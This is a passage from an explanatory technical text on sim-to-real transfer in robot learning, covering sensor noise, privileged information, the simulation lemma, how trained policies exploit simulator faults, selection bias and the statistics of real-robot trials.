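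Missing pixels in a depth image can do more harm when they are clustered than when they are scattered. In simulated tests, *WorldSketch* (2026) degraded the depth images of a robot that plans with a model of the scene instead of using a policy learned by reinforcement. Deleting 10% of the pixels at random did not reduce successes, with 21 in 30 episodes against 20 without deletions. Deleting six patches reduced successes from 18 to 11 in 28 episodes, though the test exaggerated the damage because the robot could not re-aim its camera. A program can fill in a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but a patch may contain the whole edge of an object. The value assigned to missing pixels can also be misleading. *HIGenNTO* (2026) gives them the same value as distant ones, so missing pixels in an image of a floor could look like a hole in the floor.

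Motion sensors drift. A gyroscope measures how fast the robot is turning, and software adds up the measurements to estimate the robot's orientation. A constant error of 0.04 radians per second, the largest that Sun and colleagues simulated, adds up to 23° in ten seconds. The robot can use the direction of gravity to correct its tilt but not its heading. Terrain maps also drift when a robot places each new scan by adding up its own movements, so the map gradually shifts relative to its feet. Sun and colleagues consider this worse for humanoids, which fall if they miss a foothold.

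Drift is an extreme case of persistent error. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real sensor noise is often correlated over time and depends on motion, temperature and the surface being measured, while many simulators use Gaussian noise of fixed size. If the simulator also draws that noise independently at each step, a policy with memory can learn to average it away. If each reading has a typical error of 1 cm, averaging 25 independent readings reduces the error to 0.2 cm. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average is still off by about 0.83 cm, and averaging does not reduce a constant offset at all. The policy may therefore rely far too much on its average when it runs on the robot. *HIGenNTO* avoids this by keeping the camera's misalignment fixed across a sequence of images while generating new temporary holes in each image.

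### From one wrong observation to an unfamiliar state

A wrong reading can spoil more than one action, because each action changes the robot's state, which determines the next reading. If the estimate of a wineglass's pose is wrong and the hand pushes the glass the wrong way, the glass may tilt into a pose that is harder to recognise, and the next estimate may be worse. Chuang and colleagues' robot hand dropped the wineglass in 51 of 300 attempts with the wrist camera and in 3 with motion capture.

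A policy that can't recover from errors does badly even if they are rare. With a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, only about 13% of 200-step episodes succeed (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Policies trained to imitate demonstrations are especially vulnerable because good demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. A reinforcement learning agent can learn to correct its own mistakes, but in simulation it makes only those that simulated observations cause. A real robot that mistakes a mirror for a doorway can end up in a situation that never arose in training, even if the simulator computes every collision correctly.

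According to *Physical AI* (2026), a typical symptom of a mismatch between real and simulated sensors is that the robot executes a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Engineers can check for a mismatch by putting the real and simulated robots in the same state and comparing their sensor readings and delays.

### Information that exists only in the simulator

A simulator stores the exact position of every object and the force at every contact, because it needs them to compute the next state. Roboticists call such data *privileged information* when the real robot cannot sense it. Training can use it as long as the final policy runs without it.

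The critic is a convenient place for it, because the critic never goes onto the robot. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) introduced the arrangement. The critic received the simulator's full state, while the policy, also called the actor, received only rendered images. In a common variant, training uses the critic's error after each step,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V the critic's estimate, s the state and s′ the next state. Here δ plays the same part as the advantage in PPO. A critic with exact positions can judge actions more accurately than one that has to work from images.

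*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) objects that the images in the 2017 tests showed nearly the whole workspace, so the critic had little information that the policy lacked. A policy with memory is a harder case. Two robots in identical states may remember different things and act differently, so a single value V(s) can't be right for both.

Another approach is to train a *teacher* policy with privileged information and then train a *student*, which receives only what the robot's sensors provide, to reproduce the teacher's actions. Chuang and colleagues found that the teacher learned much faster than a policy trained the same way on noisy, delayed readings. With the knife, the teacher completed 2.27 goals per episode and the other policy completed 1.12. Sun and colleagues gave their teacher 693 exact ground heights and their student distorted depth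 images. They used a method called DAgger, in which the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, so the student got corrections in the states that its own mistakes produced.

A policy that depends on privileged information can't run on a real robot until engineers provide a substitute. Chuang and colleagues' first policy gets accurate enough poses from motion capture, but it works only inside the ring of cameras. If the poses came from wrist-camera estimates instead, the policy would act on errors it had never had to tolerate.

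A student can also fail because it copies choices that make sense only with the teacher's information. Suppose an object is under one of two identical cups, one 10 cm to the left of the hand and the other 10 cm to the right. The teacher is given the object's position and always reaches for the correct cup, but the student's images look the same in both cases. If training minimises the squared difference from the teacher's action, the student learns the average of the two actions and reaches between the cups. More demonstrations do not fix this. Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations could at least teach it to pick one cup, or to lift one and look.

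### Finding objects in real homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a wheeled robot into six unfamiliar homes to find a bed, chair, couch, potted plant, toilet or television. The robot had a colour and depth camera. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30° or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right kind of object.

The study compared an *end-to-end* policy, in which one network receives the images and outputs movements, with a *modular* system that divides the work. In the modular system, a network trained on real photographs labels the objects in each image. The system then uses depth readings to place those objects on an overhead map. A learned exploration policy chooses where on the map to look next, and a conventional planner computes the movements.

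The modular system succeeded in 81% of simulated episodes and 90% of the 60 real ones. Gervet and colleagues compare two different policies when they report that end-to-end learning fell from 77% in simulation to 23% on the robot. The 77% policy first imitated 80,000 human demonstrations recorded in the simulator, then trained by reinforcement learning for 150 million steps, rewarded only for finding the object. It failed all ten attempts in a real home. Gervet and colleagues then trained three variants, each adding one change to the one before.

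| End-to-end policy | Success in simulation | Successes in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| Camera settings matched to the robot | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| Object labels from a network trained on real photographs | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| No reinforcement learning | 48% | 3 of 10 |

Gervet and colleagues chose the last policy, trained purely by imitation, for all six homes, where it scored 23%. The modular system's exploration policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting closer to the object, so the comparison isn't evidence that reinforcement learning transfers worse than imitation. They conclude that the reinforcement stage can overfit to the simulator, but the difference between one success in ten and three in ten is too small to establish this.

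The three-way split from the first section helps here, with success rates as returns and the modular system standing in for the best real-world policy:

90 − 23 = (90 − 81) + (81 − 48) + (48 − 23) = 9 + 33 + 25

About half of the 67 points were already lost in simulation. This split is rough because the simulated homes differed from the real ones and the robot had 500 steps in simulation but 200 in reality. However, the policy scored about the same in a scanned copy of one of the real homes (50%) as in the other simulated homes.

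Gervet and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to the difference between rendered and real images. A labelling network trained in simulation had an average precision of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The modular system's map holds only object types, obstacles and explored areas in 5 cm cells, and it looks much the same in simulation and in reality. The image difference convincingly explains the labelling errors, but it explains the end-to-end policy's failures less completely. That policy also revisited rooms and failed to stop near objects it had detected, and poor memory or exploration could contribute to both.

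Five of the modular system's six real failures came from depth errors. For example, noise closed a doorway on the map, and a mirror produced a second bed. The simulator provided perfect depth readings, so it could not have revealed these problems. More than half of the simulated failures came from mislabelled objects, which caused none of the real ones, so a developer relying on the simulator would have improved the wrong module. Adding depth noise to the simulation does not always help. When Gervet and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy with a generic model of depth noise, it did worse on the robot.

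### A humanoid that uses colour images

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li et al., 2026) shows that a policy trained on rendered colour images can now work in unfamiliar real rooms. A Unitree G1 humanoid walks to a bowl and picks it up using cameras on its head and wrist. A script with access to information the policy didn't have produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated scenes, with varied textures, lighting and camera positions. The policy learned to imitate these, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A separate, already trained controller handled balance and walking.

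| Training | Simulation (100 trials) | Real robot (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 56.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% |

The final policy scored about ten percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation. The standard errors are 3.8 and 8.1 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. Rayyan and colleagues also chose the best version of the policy using the same 100 simulated starts on which they report its results, which probably raises the simulated figure a little.

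Imitation had stopped improving because the policy couldn't observe which phase the script was in. The script tracked its progress through fixed phases (reach, descend, close, lift), but the policy had to guess the phase from a single set of images and joint readings. It often tried to grasp from too far away. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 didn't help, but reinforcement learning taught the policy to walk closer first. The gain was about as large on the robot as in simulation, so reinforcement learning in simulation doesn't necessarily make transfer worse.

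The choice of image network mattered a lot. Rayyan and colleagues used DINOv3, a pretrained network that they left unchanged. When they replaced it with SigLIP, another pretrained network, the imitation-only policy still scored 42% in simulation but failed all ten real trials. If its true success rate on the robot were also 42%, it would fail ten trials in a row about 0.4% of the time. A version that kept DINOv3 but specified joint targets as absolute positions, instead of changes from the current position, also failed all ten, so the images were not the only weak point. The 73.3% figure is for bowls alone. A version for many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation, but Rayyan and colleagues give no success rate for it on the robot.

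### What depth images, keypoints and modules give up

Engineers can also narrow the perception gap by giving the policy less visual information. Depth images remove colour and most effects of lighting, but the policy then can't distinguish objects of the same shape. Depth cameras also read shiny surfaces poorly, so Chuang and colleagues covered their glossy lightbulb with tape.

Cleaning up the real images helps too. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) adds false gaps to the simulated images and fills in the gaps in the robot's real images. *LadderMan* (2026) uses a pretrained network to compute cleaner depth from the two camera views, which reduces the need for simulated noise. Chuang and colleagues also used such a network, but their knife and wineglass policies still lost more than 30 points.

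A policy can also learn to walk with little or no vision, but only on some terrain. In *CAP* (2026), a G1 humanoid completed 20 of 20 trials with a clear camera. With the camera covered, it completed 5 of 20, all on stairs, and failed every trial on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain. A robot can presumably feel a stair with its foot, but it has to detect a gap before stepping into it.

*Keypoints* reduce an image to the coordinates of a few chosen points, such as the rim and handle of a cup. A simulator can compute them exactly, and differences in texture no longer affect the policy directly. But the policy gets no information about what lies between the points, including obstacles, and a detector that confuses two points gives it a precise but wrong position. Some quantities also can't be recovered from an image. A wineglass looks the same however far it is rotated around its stem, so Chuang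 and colleagues specified only the stem's direction in the goals for the wineglass.

A modular system lets engineers inspect and replace each part separately. Gervet and colleagues could change the labelling network without retraining the exploration policy, whereas the end-to-end policy needed retraining. But a modular system can use only the information its designers chose to pass between modules. A map with 5 cm cells and six types of object is enough to find a couch, but it would be too coarse for Chuang and colleagues' robot hand, which had to bring a knife to within 2 cm of its target.

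## How training exploits simulator errors

Most simulator errors are tiny at any single step. ANYmal's policy acts fifty times a second, and between actions even a crude motor model can't move a simulated leg far from where the real one would be. But errors accumulate over an episode, and training pushes the policy towards situations where these errors raise its score.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a classic result, limits how much the errors can add up to. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on exploration. The formula in the first section measured the simulator's error as a distance between next states, but the lemma uses probabilities, so it also covers environments that involve chance.

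Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, which makes 1/(1−γ) the largest possible return. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most e in *total variation*. This means that moving a share e of the probability, at most, would turn one distribution into the other. Then, for any policy π,

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γe / (1−γ)²

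Let V_real(s) and V_sim(s) be the policy's expected return from state s in the real and simulated environments, and let Δ be the largest difference between them in any state. The first reward is the same in both environments, so the difference must come from the next state onwards. The proof then uses a mixed case, in which the simulator generates the next state and the real environment generates every state after that.

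1. Going from reality to the mixed case changes only the probabilities of the next state. At most a share e of the probability moves, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so the expected return changes by at most e/(1−γ).
2. Going from the mixed case to the simulator changes only what happens after the next state. By the definition of Δ, this changes the expected return by at most Δ.

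Both changes lie one step in the future, so γ multiplies both:

Δ ≤ γe/(1−γ) + γΔ

Solving for Δ gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can reduce the return, and the other reflects the number of steps at which one can occur.

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, which is nearly the largest possible return, 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, even for a simulator that gets 99% of the probability right at every step.

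Lobel and Parr show that the bound is too pessimistic, though not by enough to make it reassuring. The proof lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so after more than 100 steps it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact, the two environments still share at least (1−e)ᵗ of the probability after t steps. Using this gives

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e))

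which is about 50 for the same numbers. Without further assumptions no smaller bound is possible, because a very simple example reaches it. Put in terms of a robot, it earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing after it falls. If it never falls in simulation but has a 1% chance of falling at each real step, its return is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality.

These bounds limit the difference between a single policy's performance in simulation and in the real world. The loss from running the simulator's best policy instead of the best real-world policy can be up to twice the bound. This is because, in the three-way split from the first section, the middle bracket can't be positive if L is the best policy in the simulator, but each of the other two can be as large as the bound.

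### Why real gaps are usually smaller

Many robots perform much better than the lemma guarantees. ANYmal, for example, ran almost as fast in reality as in simulation. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (2020), a workshop summary, describes a two-legged walking robot whose controller transferred without domain randomization, even though its simulator had known limits in modelling contacts.

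One reason is that the lemma assumes the worst error in every state, and a policy visits only some of them. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · (average total variation)

If the policy encounters the 1% error on only one step in a hundred, the average error is 0.0001 and the bound falls to about 2, even though the constant in front has doubled.

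The lemma also assumes that each wrong transition swaps the best possible state for the worst. A foot that lands a centimetre off usually leaves the robot in a state almost as good, because the policy corrects its balance at the next step. If the correct and wrong states never differ in value by more than 1 point, the same proof gives a bound of γe/(1−γ), or about 1 point instead of 99.

Some errors don't affect the return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the scene badly but gives every policy the correct return. Total variation can also be large for errors that barely affect the return. If a deterministic simulator puts a foot one micrometre from where it really lands, the two distributions don't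 overlap and e is 1, the same as for an error of a metre.

All of this makes small gaps plausible for a policy chosen without regard to the simulator's errors. Training doesn't choose policies that way.

### Why training makes the errors matter more

The average error in the second bound depends on which states the policy visits, and those states change during training. PPO increases the probability of any action with a positive advantage, whether the advantage comes from good balance or from a fault in the contact solver. The agent can't distinguish the two because all its experience comes from the simulator.

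Suppose a simulator fault adds 0.5 to the reward whenever a policy triggers it, and an untrained policy triggers it on 1% of its steps. The fault then adds an average of 0.005 per step, which is too little to notice easily. If the trained policy triggers it on every step, the fault adds 50 points of discounted return at γ = 0.99. The simulator hasn't changed, and it would still look accurate on data from the untrained policy.

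Dann and colleagues make this argument about simulators learned from data, which are normally trained to minimise average prediction error. They point out that such a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to return to that transition repeatedly.

If the simulator instead makes a good movement look bad, as may have happened with Minitaur's gallop, the policy stops using it, so training gathers little further experience of it.

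Simulators can be wrong about human behavior as well as physics. Aljalbout and colleagues note that engineers usually simulate people with preset movements and simple reactions, and that a policy may exploit these inaccuracies. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, the policy might learn to drive straight at them.

Some well-known exploits take advantage of the reward rather than simulator errors. In one case, a program that evolved simulated creatures to move produced tall ones that fell over and somersaulted instead of walking. A tall body would also fall over in reality, so a better simulator would not have prevented this. By contrast, agents in OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek exploited flaws in the physics engine when they learned to "surf" on top of obstacles.

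### Choosing the best of many policies

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score can exploit simulator errors, even with a simple learning algorithm. Suppose a team has N policies that would all do equally well on the robot, and the simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A policy picked at random would be scored correctly on average. But the policy with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, which averages about 1.5s for N = 10, 2.5s for N = 100 and 3.2s for N = 1,000.

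If every policy would succeed 70% of the time on the robot and s, the standard deviation of the simulator's error, is 5 percentage points, the best of ten policies will score about 78% in simulation, the best of a hundred 83% and the best of a thousand 86%. Each of these policies will still succeed only 70% of the time on the robot. The same selection effect occurs on a smaller scale when an algorithm selects actions whose value its critic overestimates.

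Running more simulated episodes reduces the part of s that comes from luck in the test runs, but not the part that comes from wrong physics, because a policy that benefits from an error in how the simulator models contact benefits in every episode. An error that raises all policies' scores equally isn't part of s. It makes the simulated scores too high but doesn't change which policy scores highest.

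Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score usually still helps, because policies differ in true quality. If true returns vary between policies as much as the simulator's errors do, half of the top-scoring policy's lead over the average is real. The best of a hundred policies would appear to lead by about 3.5s, where s is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors, and would lead by about 1.8s on the robot.

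If simulator errors are normally distributed, going from 100 policies to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the overestimate from picking the highest-scoring policy. Exploits are rare but large, so the number of policies matters more. If one policy in 200 exploits a fault that adds 10 standard deviations to its score, a batch of ten has a 5% chance of containing such a policy, and a batch of a thousand has a 99% chance. Training is also more likely than random sampling to find exploits, because each update moves the policy in the direction that raised the score. But successive versions of a policy are similar and share most of their errors, so a million updates amount to fewer than a million independent draws.

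### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues define a version of this effect for domain randomization. Let J(π) be the policy's expected return across the whole distribution of simulated worlds, and Ĵₙ(π) its average return in n sampled worlds. Training can maximise only Ĵₙ. The *simulation optimization bias* is

b = E[ max over π of Ĵₙ(π) ] − max over π of J(π) ≥ 0

The difference between the expected highest average score over n sampled worlds and the true optimum can't be negative. The truly best policy's average score over those worlds equals the true optimum in expectation, and the highest score is always at least as high as that policy's score. The difference is usually positive, because the policy that scores highest in those worlds has partly adapted to accidents of the sample.

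In one example, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus and must set the spring for the lowest possible throw without knowing which planet it is. When the setting was optimised on 30 sampled placements, the throw looked on average 0.91 m lower than the best expected throw really is. This bias shrinks as the number of sampled placements grows.

They can't calculate the bias directly for a robot, so their stopping test estimates how much a trained policy could still improve:

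1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled worlds.
2. Sample several new sets of worlds. For each set, continue training a copy of the candidate on it, which gives a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and the reference policy in each new world, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Resample these differences many times to obtain an upper confidence limit on their average.
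5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of worlds and start again.

A candidate policy that has merely adapted to the simulated worlds it was trained in will perform clearly worse in new ones than reference policies trained there. Most of the computation in this comparison goes into training the reference policies, which never run on the robot. The comparison also depends on the learning algorithm, because a poor candidate will look good if the algorithm produces poor reference policies.

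The test assumes that the real robot is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated worlds, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. If every sampled world has the same faulty contact solver, the candidate and reference policies can all exploit it, and the test won't detect the problem.

The method was tested on two small machines, one that balances a ball at the centre of a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. A PPO policy trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Policies trained in varied simulated worlds with the stopping test mostly transferred, but so did policies from an older method that varied the worlds without the test. The trials are therefore good evidence for varying the simulated worlds, but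 they don't show that the stopping test helped.

### Early evolutionary robotics

Roboticists knew about the problem long before deep learning. In evolutionary robotics, a program scores a population of controllers in simulation, keeps the best, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process for many generations. This process consists almost entirely of the selection described above.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, credits Brooks with warning in 1992 about controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors while evolving controllers, and achieved what the review calls arguably the first transfer from simulation to a robot. Noise defeats many exploits because a trick that depends on exact timing or position no longer scores well on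 average.

Two years later, Jakobi went further and proposed that a simulation's inaccuracies don't matter as long as controllers evolve to be reliably fit in it. This is true only if the controllers stay fit under the specific ways reality differs from the simulation. For example, randomizing 25 parameters did not prepare the simulated Minitaur in the second section for a different motor equation.

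In 2010, Koos and colleagues suggested that the controllers that perform best in simulation often depend on badly simulated phenomena, so a search should balance simulated performance against how well controllers transfer to the real robot. In 2013, they ran some of the evolved controllers on the real robot and fitted a model that predicted real performance from a controller's parameters. This uses far fewer real trials than training on the robot, though the predictions are presumably least reliable for controllers unlike those already tried.

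### Navigation agents that slid along walls

The best-documented exploit in robot navigation comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019). The paper used the Habitat simulator, the basis of a public competition in 2019, to train agents to drive a small wheeled robot to given coordinates. The agent could turn 30°, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

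When a simulated agent hit a wall at an angle, the Habitat simulator let it slide along the wall, as video games do, and agents learned to exploit this. Habitat measured the distance covered by each move as a straight line from start to end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The real robot couldn't slide this way because its bump sensors made it stop on contact.

Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents with a version of PPO for 500 million steps each. The agents differed in their cameras, in how much random error the simulator added to their movements, and in whether the training simulator allowed sliding. The researchers then scanned a real room in three layouts with cardboard obstacles and ran every agent on the same routes in the room and in its digital copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

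They compared the two sets of results using the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and about 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict which agent will do better in reality. With the competition's settings, the coefficient for success rate was 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

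Kadian and colleagues then switched off sliding in the test simulator, without retraining the agents, and the coefficient rose to 0.844. The coefficient for a second score, which also rewards short routes, rose from 0.603 to 0.875. By this second score, the simulator's ranking had 5 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from 9.

The following averages, calculated from their results for the second score, show how much the agents had gained from sliding.

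| Sliding during training | Copy of the room, sliding on | Copy of the room, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed (3 agents) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Not allowed (6 agents) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The scores of agents trained with sliding fell by 0.16 when they moved from the competition's settings to the real room, twice the drop for agents trained without it. But they didn't do worse than the other agents in the real room. Kadian and colleagues write that policies of this kind "fail disastrously" in the real world, which seems too strong for these averages. Also, only the agents trained without sliding had trained with random movement errors. The experiment therefore shows that sliding inflated scores in simulation, but it doesn't show that removing sliding from training produces a better robot.

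The correlation of 0.844 is probably a little too high as well. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of movement error, and kept the one with the highest correlation on the same nine agents. This is the same selection effect, applied to simulators. It is probably mild, because 22 is a small number of settings and the real robot doesn't slide, which is a reason to turn sliding off regardless of the correlation.

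### The Open Ant

In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues describe a small four-legged robot modelled on a popular simulated one. They trained 2,304 policies with SAC in simulation, using different settings and no domain randomization, to walk back and forth. They then picked ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm/s, the fastest they had seen, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. (An appendix gives the totals as 6,912 policies trained and eleven tested.)

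All of the policies tested on the robot walked in the right direction, so a simulator can be good enough for transfer without randomization. But the policy that was fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. The selection effect predicts such a drop, because the speed of the fastest of 2,304 policies is likely to depend more on simulator error than the speed of policies in the middle of the range.

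But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Each policy had a single run, and with some policies the robot often got tangled in its cables. If simulated speed were unrelated to real speed, the fastest policy in simulation would still come sixth or lower on the real robot half the time by chance. Lupu and colleagues conclude only that a researcher can't rely on simulation to find the best policy if it doesn't rank policies correctly.

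The transfer also succeeded only after Lupu and colleagues had corrected the simulator. In earlier experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly, which pushed the simulated robot forward but not the real one. To fix this, they sent rapid commands to the simulated motors, watched whether the robot slid across the floor, and adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until it stopped sliding. They also slowed the simulated motors' response to prevent jerky movements.

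Dann and colleagues propose automating this search for faults. One program looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and another adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. They prove that the search is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step, as measured by a critic. They report that the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. They tested it on a controlled two-dimensional problem, so it still needs to be tested on a robot, where every comparison with reality requires physical trials.

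### Measuring the gap

The performance gap is the most direct measure, but it describes only one policy. A correlation coefficient measures how closely simulated scores track real ones across a group of policies. If three policies score 95, 85 and 75 in simulation and 50, 40 and 30 on the robot, the correlation is a perfect 1, although each policy has lost 45 points. Such a simulator is good for choosing between policies, but its scores alone can't establish whether any of them is safe to run.

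Muratore, Ramos and colleagues take a coefficient near 0 as a sign that the agent exploited the simulator, but it can also have more ordinary causes. If a test is so easy in simulation that nearly every policy succeeds, as in Kadian and colleagues' first comparison, the simulation scores hardly vary and can't predict performance on the real robot. Poor scans can also lower the coefficient; deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the digital room reduced it by 23%.

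Simulated scores predict real results better when the simulation closely matches the real set-up, even for policies that never trained in simulation. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares policies that learned four manipulation tasks from real demonstrations. Their real results correlated at −0.475 with scores on a general simulated benchmark and at 0.895 with scores in a simulation built to resemble the real experiments. Choosing policies by the general benchmark would have tended to favour those that did worse in reality.

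*Replay error* is the difference in position between a recorded movement and the simulator's replay of it. Measuring it tests the simulator without involving a new policy. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report that Collins and colleagues measured it in 2019 for five physics engines, using motion capture to track the real positions. The engines reproduced the robot's own movement well but were less accurate when the robot pushed objects.

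The humanoid experiments in the second section showed that a more accurate replay doesn't guarantee a better policy. Even when replay error is low, a policy can seriously exploit the simulator through movements that nobody recorded.

A sim-to-sim test, which runs the policy in a second simulator, doesn't require a robot. A policy that fails probably depends on some peculiarity of its training simulator. Passing is weaker evidence that the policy has no such dependence, because the two simulators may share the same simplifications.

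### How many real trials the evidence rests on

Real trials are slow, so many claims about transfer are based on a few dozen runs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for several results, calculated with Wilson's method. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true success rate.

| Result on the real robot | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
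| Open Ant policies that walked | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Baxter turning a tool to a chosen angle | 28 of 30 | 79–98% |
| Humanoid picking up a bowl | 22 of 30 | 56–86% |
| Imitation-only navigation policy in one home | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Ball-balancing policy trained in one simulated world | 2 of 40 | 1–17% |

Some of these results are clear despite the small number of trials. The ball-balancing policy had solved its task in simulation, and bad luck can't plausibly explain why it succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials. The humanoid result is less certain, because its interval includes a failure rate of almost half.

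Comparing two policies takes many more trials than showing that one of them works. A team needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. At the six minutes per run that Kadian and colleagues needed, one comparison would take 40 hours, about as long as they spent on all nine agents.

Correlations are even less certain, because each policy counts as one data point however often it runs. With nine agents, a coefficient of 0.844 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97, and one of 0.18 has an interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.75. The first interval is too wide for 0.844 to be a precise measure of how well Habitat predicts reality. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the sliding fix had no effect, because both coefficients use the same agents and the same real runs.

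These intervals assume independent trials, but repeated runs on one robot in one room share the same floor, lighting and battery. They also do not cover variation between training runs. Thirty trials of one policy measure only that policy, and the same algorithm might have produced a much worse one with a different seed.

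## Learning algorithms that settle on a poor policy

The learning algorithm may settle on a poor policy even in a perfect simulator, and the robot will then perform as badly in reality as it did in simulation. This loss is the training shortfall from the first section.

A learning algorithm can settle on a poor policy because it never tried the better behaviour, because its critic estimated the values of actions inaccurately, or because its estimates became unstable. A setting or random seed that seemed unimportant can also cause this.

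### Too little exploration

An agent learns only from what it has tried. The basic policy-gradient update, which PPO refines, changes the policy's weights θ after each action:

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable in state s. An action the agent never samples contributes nothing to the update. The policy can therefore get stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the return, although a large change would raise it.

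In a well-known example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and is rewarded for forward speed, learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first learned from random movements that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a hard push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. On this account, once the robot was flipping reliably, it was easier to learn to wriggle forward from where it landed than to get up and run.

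Nobody confirmed that sequence, but it is plausible. Suppose that getting up takes ten particular actions in a row and that random exploration picks each one 10% of the time. The chance of picking all ten in order is then one in ten billion, so the 147 million steps that Rudin and colleagues used to train ANYmal would have less than a 2% chance of containing them. Rewarding partial success would make the search much easier, but a reward for forward speed gives the robot no credit for getting halfway up.

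Unlucky initial weights can also make an algorithm settle on a poor policy. Another of Irpan's failed runs used Reacher, a simulated two-part arm that has to bring its tip to a target. The network's random initial weights produced very large outputs, so nearly every action pushed as hard as possible in one direction or the other, and the arm spun at high speed. To stop it, the agent would have needed to take several suitable actions in a row, and it never happened to try them.

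Irpan thinks agents get stuck in local optima much more often than they exploit a badly written reward. Adding randomness to an agent's actions helps only up to a point, because an agent that acts mostly at random gathers little useful data about the task.

### Value estimates that are too high

An agent that has tried a good action may still abandon it if the critic overrates another. Q-learning, an older method on which SAC's critic builds, trains the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

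y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. The target contains another of the critic's own estimates, a technique called *bootstrapping*. It allows the critic to learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end.

The maximum causes the trouble. If the critic's estimates are too high for some actions and too low for others, the highest estimate probably has a positive error, just as the best-scoring of many policies probably owes part of its score to luck. Let b be the average amount by which these errors raise the maximum, and suppose it is the same in every state. Each estimate inherits the excess E from the next state and adds to it, so

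E = γ(E + b), which gives E = γb / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the accumulated overestimate E is 99 times the per-step bias b, so a bias of 0.1 points per step grows to almost 10 points of return. In practice, the error varies from state to state, which can make a bad state look good. If the overestimate were the same everywhere, it would do no harm, because the choice of action depends only on which estimate is highest.

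Algorithms for robots usually don't compute this maximum, because a joint can take any of infinitely many target angles. Many of them instead change the policy's weights φ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

φ ← φ + η · ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇φ π(s)

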